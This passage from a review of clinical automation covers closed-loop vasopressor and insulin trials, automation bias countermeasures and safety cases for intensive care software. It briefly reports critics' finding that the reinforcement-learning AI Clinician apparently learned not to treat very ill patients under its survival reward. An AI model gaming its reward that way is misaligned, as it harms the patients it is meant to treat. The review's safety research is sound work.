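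A reading that is stuck at 55, perhaps because of a software fault, is more dangerous. The reading doesn't rise when the drug works, so the controller keeps raising the dose until it reaches a limit or somebody intervenes. The approval step could then save the patient, but only if the clinician takes a cuff pressure. A clinician who looks at the same monitor will see 55 and have good reason to approve the increase.

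A closed-loop system can increase the dose unless the nurse intervenes, whereas software that only recommends doses leaves the infusion unchanged until the nurse acts. A nurse who fails to stop a wrong increase in a closed loop therefore makes an omission error, rather than the commission error of following a wrong recommendation.

### Closer control of blood pressure

Alexandre Joosten, Joseph Rinehart and Maxime Cannesson developed a newer noradrenaline controller, which runs on a laptop connected to a monitor and a syringe pump. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden, 2022) reports a trial of it in Lyon in patients who had just had heart surgery. *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at two hospitals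 near Paris in patients who had just had major abdominal surgery, mostly liver transplants. In both trials, intensive care nurses adjusted the drug by hand for the comparison group.

| | Desebbe and colleagues | Coeckelenbergh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (closed loop / manual) | 20 / 17 | 26 / 27 |
| Duration | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Target pressure | 65–75 mmHg | 80–90 mmHg |
| Time in target (closed loop / manual) | 95% / 66% | 80% / 42% |
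| Time below target (closed loop / manual) | 1.4% / 12.5% | 1% / 26% |
| Time above target (closed loop / manual) | 3.2% / 20.6% | No significant difference |

The percentages are medians. In Lyon, patients had low pressure for about 15 minutes in two hours with manual control and for less than two minutes with the closed loop. Most of the low pressure was mild. Even the manual group spent only 1.1% of the time, or just over a minute, below 60 mmHg.

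The controller changed the rate a median of 581 times, about once every 13 seconds, while the nurses changed it 13 times. Each nurse had two or three patients and could not have adjusted it that often. Clinicians in Lyon never overrode the controller, and Desebbe and colleagues recorded no system errors. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues also saw no controller failures.

The second trial probably exaggerates the closed loop's advantage. Its target of 80 to 90 mmHg was higher than usual, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may have been used to aiming lower. The Lyon trial used the hospital's normal target, so its comparison is fairer.

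Both trials also measured success with the same monitor that supplied the controller's readings. If a sensor had been in the wrong place, the trial would have counted time as in target based on false pressure readings. Such errors are unlikely to explain such large differences, but a high score does not rule out the sensor error described above.

In the French septic shock trial, 19 patients had the closed loop and 20 had manual control. Patients came off noradrenaline after a median of 28.5 hours with the closed loop and 57.5 hours without it. Doctors adjusted the dose for the manual group, and the unit had no protocol for nurses to reduce it. The computer recalculated the dose every seven minutes, whereas a doctor with other patients might not review it for hours. A protocol that let nurses lower the rate might have achieved some of the same reduction in time on the drug without a closed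 loop.

Seven patients in each group died within 28 days, and time on a ventilator did not differ significantly. The paper also reports a fall in total noradrenaline from 1.4 to 0.6 micrograms/kg, but these figures must be in milligrams/kg, because the patients started on more than 0.5 micrograms/kg per minute.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined these three trials with three others, for a total of 215 patients. One of the others, *Control of mean arterial pressure using a closed-loop system for norepinephrine infusion* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues), covered 18 patients with severe brain injury for four hours each. In the five trials that measured time in target, closed-loop systems increased it by an average of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval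 20 to 47) and cut time with low pressure by 18 points.

The review found no significant difference in complications, and none of the trials that reported length of stay in intensive care found a significant difference in that. This may reflect the small number of patients. Two hours of better blood pressure control is also unlikely to change how someone recovers from a liver transplant. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the pooled blood pressure results as coming only from surgical patients, but the 176 patients in that analysis include the 18 with brain injuries. They searched for trials up to June 2025, and the newest they found were from 2024.

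### Closed-loop insulin

Insulin poses a different problem because glucose responds more slowly than blood pressure, and too much insulin can cause brain damage. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (2013), Leelarathna, English and colleagues compared a closed loop with the unit's usual paper protocol in 24 patients in a Cambridge intensive care unit, most of whom had injuries or had undergone brain surgery. Twelve patients were assigned to each method for up to 48 hours.

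A sensor under the skin measured glucose every minute. Every five minutes, a computer predicted how glucose would change over the next hour or more and adjusted the insulin infusion. If glucose was low, the computer could also start a sugar infusion. Safety rules capped both infusions and stopped insulin when glucose fell too far below the target. When the sensor was unavailable, the system used results from hourly blood samples, which staff entered by hand.

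Patients on the closed loop spent a median of 54.3% of the time between 6 and 8 mmol/L, compared with 18.5% for those on the paper protocol. This comparison favors the closed loop because the paper protocol aimed for 7 to 10 mmol/L. Over a fairer range of 4 to 10 mmol/L, the closed loop's advantage was smaller but still substantial (93.3% against 73.2%). No patient in either group had a reading below 4 mmol/L, the trial's threshold for low glucose.

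Nurses did not have to decide on insulin doses, but staff still had to check the sensor with blood tests, a median of 9.5 in the first 24 hours and seven in the next 24. Although the sensor was calibrated more often than the manufacturer recommended, about one reading in eight differed from the blood result by more than 20%. Unlike the noradrenaline trials in Lyon and Paris, this trial used blood samples to measure success, so a faulty sensor's errors could not have stayed hidden.

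Sensor accuracy is still a concern in intensive care. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring in critically ill patients* (Santamaria, Selers and Reid, 2025) studied it in 103 patients because earlier tests there had been small. Roman Hovorka, who designed the Cambridge control rule, has helped to run randomised trials in other hospital patients, including very premature babies (Beardsall, Thomson and colleagues, 2020, *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*) and adults having major abdominal surgery (Krutkyte, Goerg and colleagues, 2026, *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults*).

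### Who was watching

In Lyon, Joosten was in the intensive care unit for every patient treated with the closed-loop system, to make sure that staff used it correctly. He had helped to create the system and part-owned a company developing similar ones. He did not collect the data, so his presence need not have biased the measurements. But it makes the absence of overrides harder to interpret, since the nurses may have trusted the system because it worked or because one of its creators was nearby to deal with any trouble.

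Coeckelenbergh and colleagues kept an investigator in the patient's room for the whole two hours for safety. This was sensible in a trial, but it gave the closed-loop system a dedicated expert supervisor. A hospital that bought the system to save nurses' time would use it under different conditions.

The other two trials were somewhat closer to ordinary care. In Cambridge, a separate research nurse handled the study's tasks. In the septic shock trial, a study manager was on call day and night, and the closed loop probably ran for more than 500 hours in total. That trial could have provided evidence about supervision, but Merouani and colleagues don't report how often the alarm alerted clinicians to a change that needed their approval, how often clinicians refused, or how often doctors took over. They also removed one patient from the study, apparently before assigning patients to groups,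 because of a technical problem they don't describe.

These trials compared a working controller with manual control, so they measured the benefit of automation when it is right. They did not measure automation bias, because none of them introduced a fault to find out whether staff would notice it. Researchers could not ethically introduce faults while treating patients, but they could with a mannequin.

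### What no failures in 20 patients can show

A trial with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each patient has a probability *p* of a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Desebbe's trial had no system errors in 20 patients. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. (The exact figure is 13.9%; the rule is less accurate for small samples.) Researchers would need about 3,000 patients without an error to show that the rate was probably below one in 1,000.

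The rule also applies to hours of use. The 20 patients spent about 41 hours in total on the closed loop, so the trial is compatible with up to one failure every 14 hours or so. A unit with ten patients on closed-loop noradrenaline would accumulate 240 hours of use a day and could have as many as 18 failures daily. The real number is probably far lower, and many failures would be harmless, but the trial can't rule out 18.

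Even these limits apply only to patients like those studied. The Lyon trial excluded people with badly weakened hearts, severe kidney disease or infection before surgery. After enrollment, the researchers also excluded one patient who needed a second vasopressor and one who developed an irregular heartbeat. Such patients are common in intensive care, and their blood pressure may be harder to control.

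Closed-loop systems can be worth using even if they sometimes fail, because manual control fails too. In Lyon, patients had low blood pressure an eighth of the time when nurses adjusted the drugs. If brief periods like these damage the heart or kidneys, a controller that prevents them could save more patients than its rare failures harm. Researchers would need large trials to measure both the benefits and the harms.

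### Supervising a machine that acts first

A nurse supervising a closed loop cannot check 581 dose changes in two hours, so they have to judge whether the controller is working properly overall. Blood pressure is a poor guide to this because the controller is designed to keep it steady.

When a patient on manually controlled noradrenaline starts bleeding after surgery, the blood pressure falls, an alarm sounds and the nurse raises the dose. If this happens again a few minutes later, the nurse has a reason to ask why. A closed loop keeps the pressure near 70 by raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.3 micrograms/kg/minute. The rising dose is then the warning sign, and an alarm set only for pressure will not sound until the drug can no longer compensate.

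Desebbe and colleagues themselves warn that rising vasopressor needs can indicate blood loss or a failing heart, and that staff may miss this if they don't understand how the system works. The Brighton rule requires staff to report a doubling of the dose within six hours, but it would help only if somebody was watching the dose. The French system could double the dose in 28 minutes by raising it 20% every seven minutes.

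By titrating a drug by hand, changing the rate and waiting for a response, the nurse also learns how sensitive the patient is to it and whether that is changing. A nurse who no longer makes those adjustments has less information and less recent practice if the controller stops. The lack of practice may matter as much as it did for the Berlin students who lost their automated aid at night. The dose history on a screen could replace some of the information if the nurse looks at it.

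The time saved is still a benefit. Desebbe and colleagues point out that titration includes watching the patient between adjustments as well as making them. A nurse freed from this could examine the patient or check the lines, which would make problems easier to notice, or look after somebody else, which would make them harder to notice. The effect on safety therefore depends partly on whether the hospital uses the time to give the nurse more patients.

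### Products that warn and products that act

Most recent commercial products for intensive care do not change the dose themselves, so a clinician still has to act. BD (2025) launched a monitor whose software predicts unstable blood pressure and helps clinicians decide what to do. Bayesian Health (2026) announced clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, for software that continuously monitors patients and flags possible sepsis.

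No regulator seems to have cleared a closed-loop noradrenaline system by late 2026. The developers of the system in the Lyon trial part-own a company, Perceptive Medical, that has a Breakthrough Device Designation from the FDA, according to *Perceptive Medical*, a profile by the American medical technology consortium MTEC. This designation gives a company more contact with the regulator and faster review, but not permission to sell the device.

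### The rise and withdrawal of Sedasys

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, an American subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, got approval for Sedasys, a machine used in a much simpler setting than intensive care. Sedasys gave patients the sedative propofol and monitored their vital signs during examinations of the bowel or stomach. An anaesthetist often gives propofol because it acts quickly and too much can stop a patient breathing. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* explains that Ethicon designed the machine for use without a clinician trained in general anaesthesia.

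In 2009 a panel of outside experts advised the FDA to approve the sedation machine. The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* reports that the panel did so on the condition that the label require a team of three people to be present. The panel was willing to let the procedure go ahead without an anaesthetist as long as people were watching the patient.

The FDA rejected the application in 2010 anyway, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. The society had objected to the lack of safety data, the machine's limited monitoring of oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. These concerns were reasonable, although the society's members also stood to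 lose work to the machine.

The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports that the company appealed, then dropped the appeal when the FDA agreed to review the application again. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) announced approval in May 2013. The approval covered healthy patients having routine procedures. This kept the most difficult patients away from the machine and so reduced the need for an anaesthetist's judgement.

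The company stopped selling Sedasys in 2016. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributes the decision to poor sales, even though the machine could reportedly cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to $150–$200. AORN, an association of American operating-room nurses, reports that Ethicon explained little except that it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. AORN suggests the likely causes were weak sales forecasts, changes in how insurers paid for the procedures, and job cuts and restructuring in Johnson & Johnson's device business.

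Ethicon denied that safety played any part in the withdrawal. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a May 2015 recall, issued because disinfecting methods outside the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit. The recall concerned how hospitals cleaned the machine rather than how it controlled the drug, and no source links it to the withdrawal.

The commercial failure is therefore poor evidence that the machine was unsafe. It is also poor evidence that hospitals could safely do without the anaesthetist, because a rare breathing emergency might not have occurred during the limited rollout AORN describes, which had lasted less than a year.

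## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tried to help people catch a machine's mistakes by explaining its advice, withholding doubtful advice, letting trainees see the machine fail, adding a second checker, and having clinicians decide before they see the advice. Some of these measures reduce one kind of error, but none reliably prevents over-reliance, and few of the trials involved intensive care staff.

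### Explaining the advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad AI advice. In the study, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

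According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news site, clinicians saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They also saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians were shown heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most affected the prediction.

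Without heatmaps, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. With heatmaps, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased model lowered it by about 9. Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3-point improvement from adding heatmaps to the biased model was not statistically significant.

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from the heatmaps, a clinician had to recognize that the highlighted bone was irrelevant to pneumonia and then disregard the prediction. The trial ended in January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, before clinicians commonly used language models that can generate written explanations.

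Later results for image overlays are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an overlay raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, report that explaining software's advice reduced automation bias, but their evidence is weak. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. The software explained its advice for the last five patients only, and it wrongly advised discharge once in each set of five. The two errors concerned different patients, always shown in the same order. If clinicians caught the second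 error more often, that patient may have been more obviously ill. The explanations did not significantly change participants' trust in the software or their understanding of it.

Written reasoning has produced a better main result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients. One group had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group with no help and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis.

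Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying explanation was correct. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come partly from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

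The ranked lists had a worse effect. Radiologists gave the model's first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Showing alternatives evidently didn't stop radiologists from favouring the top one. But the formats failed on different cases, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, so these percentages don't measure exactly how much harm the lists did.

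None of these trials involved titrating a drug. In the simulated bedside study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care doctors did not look at the explanations significantly more when a recommended dose was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide a prediction that is likely to be wrong and tell the clinician to decide alone, which is called selective prediction. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, used separate readings of chest X-rays by doctors and an AI to estimate its benefit. Having the AI read first and pass uncertain X-rays to a doctor gave better results than either working alone. Such estimates assume that doctors judge a case passed to them exactly as they would without AI.

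*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour's group, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. For each of nine written cases of respiratory failure, they chose antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD, or any combination. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The results below cover only the conditions for which the software's prediction was wrong or was one of those few correct ones.

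| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left out needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong advice. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the message about a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm before starting that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. These omissions resemble the ones people make when a pump gives no warning, except that here the software displayed a notice that it was giving no prediction.

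Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians might learn from experience what a withheld prediction means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

The gain in accuracy from 50% to 55% is less certain than it looks, partly because the main analysis compared each group with the cases without AI, not with each other. The figures also aren't consistent with simple averages. An overall error rate should lie between the rates for the two kinds of error, but with predictions withheld, the overall rate was 45% and the two rates were 41% and 42%. This may be because the researchers estimated each figure with a separate statistical model.

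The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage it would lack in a hospital, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Working software has to estimate which predictions might be wrong, so clinicians would still see the wrong ones that it rated as likely to be correct. They might also trust those predictions more, having learned that the software withholds uncertain ones.

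### Training people on failures

Experiencing an automation failure may be more convincing than being warned that one can happen. In an experiment published in 2008, Manzey and two colleagues in Berlin trained 24 people to supervise a simulated plant using a diagnostic aid. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although the researchers cautioned that such training might not eliminate complacency. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less.

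In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail. About half of them also saw it miss two of the ten faults in training. During the test, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one.

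The training made no difference when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the evidence needed to reject it. The students seem to have learned that the aid could miss a fault, without becoming more sceptical of its diagnoses. A nurse who has practised with a monitor that fails to sound an alarm might similarly watch the patient more closely but still accept a bad dose recommendation. Training would therefore have to include failures of each function that staff rely on.

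Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than correct advice does, so training may not need to include many failures. The companion experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because training and testing took place in the same four-hour session, and a nurse might not encounter a real failure until months after a course. Training could reduce automation bias without preventing it, so the findings are compatible with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent it.

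No trial seems to have trained intensive care staff with deliberately faulty advice and then tested whether they caught new errors. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan (2026) conclude that AI education speeds up nurses' decisions, improves their accuracy and reduces alarm fatigue, but only three of the 34 publications they reviewed were original empirical studies. The others were reviews or overviews, apart from one plan for a future study.

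As Alsolamy and colleagues describe them, none of the three original studies measured whether nurses detected wrong advice. One compared participants before and after training, one evaluated a simulation, and one was qualitative. The first two used AI to run the teaching, which is different from teaching nurses to judge AI. A nurse could get better at talking to doctors in a virtual hospital without getting better at noticing a bad dose recommendation.

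### Adding a second checker

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested double checks with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. The nurses cared for a simulated adult with sepsis, and the researchers planted two errors.

| Error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
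| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

Double checking worked very well for the vial, which nurses can check by reading a label. It worked less well for the dose, which they have to calculate. Seven of 21 pairs found the dosing error with double checking, compared with two of 22 without it. Fisher's exact test gives about a 7% chance of a difference at least this large if double checking had no effect.

A larger trial tested independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports that they detected 66.3% of planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks. If the two nurses' chances of missing an error were unrelated, the second check should have helped more:

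expected detection = 1 − (1 − 0.663)² = 89%

The actual gain was about half of that. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, so both nurses may miss them. The researchers also found social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses with under five years' experience detected 73.0% of errors with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. More experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%.

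Double checks in working hospitals are rarely this independent. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double check, and only 36 got one. For most of the rest, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. Double checking was not clearly associated with fewer errors. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons that nurses skip checks.

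ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* recommends reserving double checks for the riskiest tasks. It cites studies of pharmacy work in which double checks caught 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. If double checks caught 33% of errors, the detection rate for wrong doses in the sepsis simulation, an error rate of 10% would fall only to 6.7%.

ISMP also notes that double checks work less well when whatever caused the first person's error is still there for the second. This seriously limits their use against automation bias, because the software shows both nurses the same wrong recommendation. Two nurses who compare only the pump's screen with the order will both miss a syringe of the wrong strength, so at least one of them has to read the label.

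### Deciding first and checking faster

The doctors at Imperial and Goddard's general practitioners all made a decision before seeing the advice, so neither study shows how much deciding first helped. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* has the same limitation because doctors judged whether each of 20 X-rays showed a collapsed lung before seeing the AI's markings, and no comparison group saw the markings first. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned intensive care staff to decide before or after seeing the same advice.

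Such a trial would need to include both correct and wrong advice, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The doctors in Goddard's study, for example, might have accepted more of the software's good corrections if they had not already written down an answer.

Making verification quicker should help if people skip it to save effort, but it is of little use to someone who sees no reason to check. The students in Lyell's study could open the drug reference from the ordering screen, yet they looked up unsafe drugs less often when the software gave no alert.

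Specific instructions may work better than general ones. ISMP summarises a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors involving the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. For a noradrenaline infusion, the equivalent might be an instruction to read the concentration on the syringe label aloud before looking at the pump. However, a checklist covers only the errors its writers anticipated. Nobody seems to have tested whether one helps intensive care staff reject a plausible but wrong dose recommendation.

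### Time, workload and rejected good advice

These measures take time that staff could spend on patients. Independent double checking added about five minutes per set of medicines in the 2026 trial. At the Sydney hospital, second nurses alone spent an estimated 133 hours a day on checks, not counting the time spent finding them. In intensive care, the second nurse usually has to leave another very sick patient. Withholding the software's advice also adds work, because clinicians have to decide those cases without it. In the selective prediction experiment, clinicians rated such cases as slightly harder.

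A measure can also make people reject good advice. To be worthwhile, it has to reduce total error:

total error rate = (share of advice that is wrong × error rate with wrong advice) + (share that is right × error rate with right advice)

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Without any countermeasure, clinicians make errors in 50% of the cases with wrong advice and 10% of those with right advice, for a total of 120 errors. A training course then makes them more sceptical. Their error rate with wrong advice falls to 30%, which reduces those errors from 25 to 15. But they also reject some good recommendations, so their error rate with right advice rises to 12%, which increases those errors from 95 to 114. Total errors therefore rise from 120 to 129.

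In a study that tested only wrong advice, the course would appear to have prevented two-fifths of the errors. When 95% of advice is right, each percentage-point increase in errors with right advice cancels a 19-point reduction in errors with wrong advice. The more accurate the software, the smaller the share of good advice people can reject before the course increases total errors.

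## What a safety case for replacing staff would have to show

A hospital that wants automation to take over work from nurses or doctors needs a safety case, which is an argument that patients would be acceptably safe afterwards. Most evidence about automation in intensive care comes from studies in which a clinician or researcher was present to catch mistakes, so a case for removing the clinician can't rely on it alone.

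### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support them. A claim might be that "no patient receives a dangerous dose of noradrenaline for more than five minutes". The evidence might be test results, an analysis or expert opinion.

A safety case supports its large claims with smaller ones. If software recommends doses to a nurse, the five-minute claim might depend on the software rarely recommending a dangerous dose and on the nurse stopping most of the dangerous ones. Tests on old records could support the first of these smaller claims, and a simulation could support the second. If the hospital then lets the software change doses itself and sends the nurse elsewhere, the second no longer applies, and the five-minute claim would hold only if the software were much safer than it previously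 needed to be.

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case for a new or modified pump. The guidance is not binding, and it covers pumps that the agency reviews by comparing them with a product already on the market. The FDA advises manufacturers to:

- analyse the hazards, including predictable misuse and single causes that could make several parts fail
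- match every hazardous situation to at least one control, and show that the control works in the finished pump
- justify the level of risk they treat as acceptable
- argue separately that the hazard analysis is complete
- keep the safety case up to date for as long as the pump is in use

FDA reviewers also compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports from pumps already in use.

The FDA counts the user, the patient and the surroundings as part of the pump system, so a pump with a nurse beside it is a different system from the same pump with a nurse watching from a desk. The agency's examples of hazards include warnings so frequent that staff ignore them and dose limits so unsuitable that staff work around them. None of the examples is of a user who takes the lack of a warning as proof that the dose is right. The FDA offers its examples only as a starting point, and a manufacturer whose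 pump acts alone would need to add that hazard.

### AMLAS and software that learns

It is harder to make a safety case for software that learns from data, because nobody writes down the rules it follows. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
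2. Turn those requirements into something measurable, such as a maximum error rate.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Test the model against the requirements.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

Each stage supplies part of the safety case, and a problem at a late stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

The first two stages matter most for replacing staff. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to consider what people contribute, including as a fallback, and to allow for automation bias when they set the requirements. In their example of cancer screening, the acceptable rates of missed and false diagnoses depend partly on how much checking and oversight there is. Likewise, an error rate for noradrenaline that is acceptable when a nurse checks each dose may be far too high when nobody does, so a hospital that removes the nurse has to return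 to stage one.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that somebody has already worked out the safety requirements for the whole system and decided how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing that decision on the performance of the existing system, on published standards or on the views of experts and users.

In a survey by Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, most data scientists accepted automated monitoring but not automated prescribing. These answers help show what risks people will accept, but they can't tell us how large the risks are.

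### Teaching the AI Clinician to avoid dangerous doses

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to AI Clinician, which recommended fluid and vasopressor doses in Imperial's 2023 experiment. AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices lead to the most numerical reward. The original version received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites critics who found that the system had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients.

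The researchers couldn't define the correct dose for every patient, because experts disagree about it. They could identify some decisions that were clearly dangerous. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* gives the example of giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* mentions five unsafe scenarios, but the published paper defines four:

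| Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with mean pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, with adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

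The researchers then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each of these unsafe decisions. Across 984,269 decision points in old intensive care records, clinicians had made unsafe decisions 2.2% of the time. The original AI Clinician chose them 2.0% of the time and the retrained version 1.9%. The retrained version chose about 2.6 fewer unsafe decisions per 1,000 than the clinicians, a relative reduction of 12%.

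This shows that developers can use a clinical hazard as a training signal, but it is weak evidence that the software is safe. The reported rates come from the same records that the researchers used for training, and they cover only the decisions that the researchers had penalised. Even so, the retrained version made nearly 19,000 unsafe decisions. A penalty discourages a choice without ruling it out. A separate hard limit could block a maximum vasopressor dose whenever blood pressure is high, and AMLAS allows developers to count such a backup towards the safety case.

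The clinicians' 2.2% isn't a true error rate either. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat, and patients with bleeding around the brain who needed unusually high blood pressure. Software that makes fewer of these decisions could therefore be departing from good judgement in some cases. Festor and colleagues did not test the system in a working unit, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

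AMLAS was written mainly for software that learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, but its worked example is a vehicle that makes deliveries.

### An autonomous insulin pump in an English unit

AI Clinician's researchers concentrated on the doses. The SAM project, which included clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, examined how a hypothetical autonomous infusion pump would change the work around it. The team described the pump's abilities on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Today's smart pumps are at level 2 because they carry out some checks themselves.

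The level 5 pump would give insulin to a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis. It would check barcodes, program itself and start without final human confirmation. It would then measure glucose continuously, learn how much insulin the patient needed and adjust the rate within set limits. A nurse would still load the syringe and take over if the pump could not control the patient's glucose. "Full automation" here describes what the pump may do by itself and does not mean the unit could manage without nurses.

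*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports 2019 interviews about this idea with 26 people: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. The intensive care unit had 16 beds and about 100 nurses, and a patient could have 6 to 12 infusions running at once. Setting up one insulin infusion by hand meant checking about 70 pieces of information.

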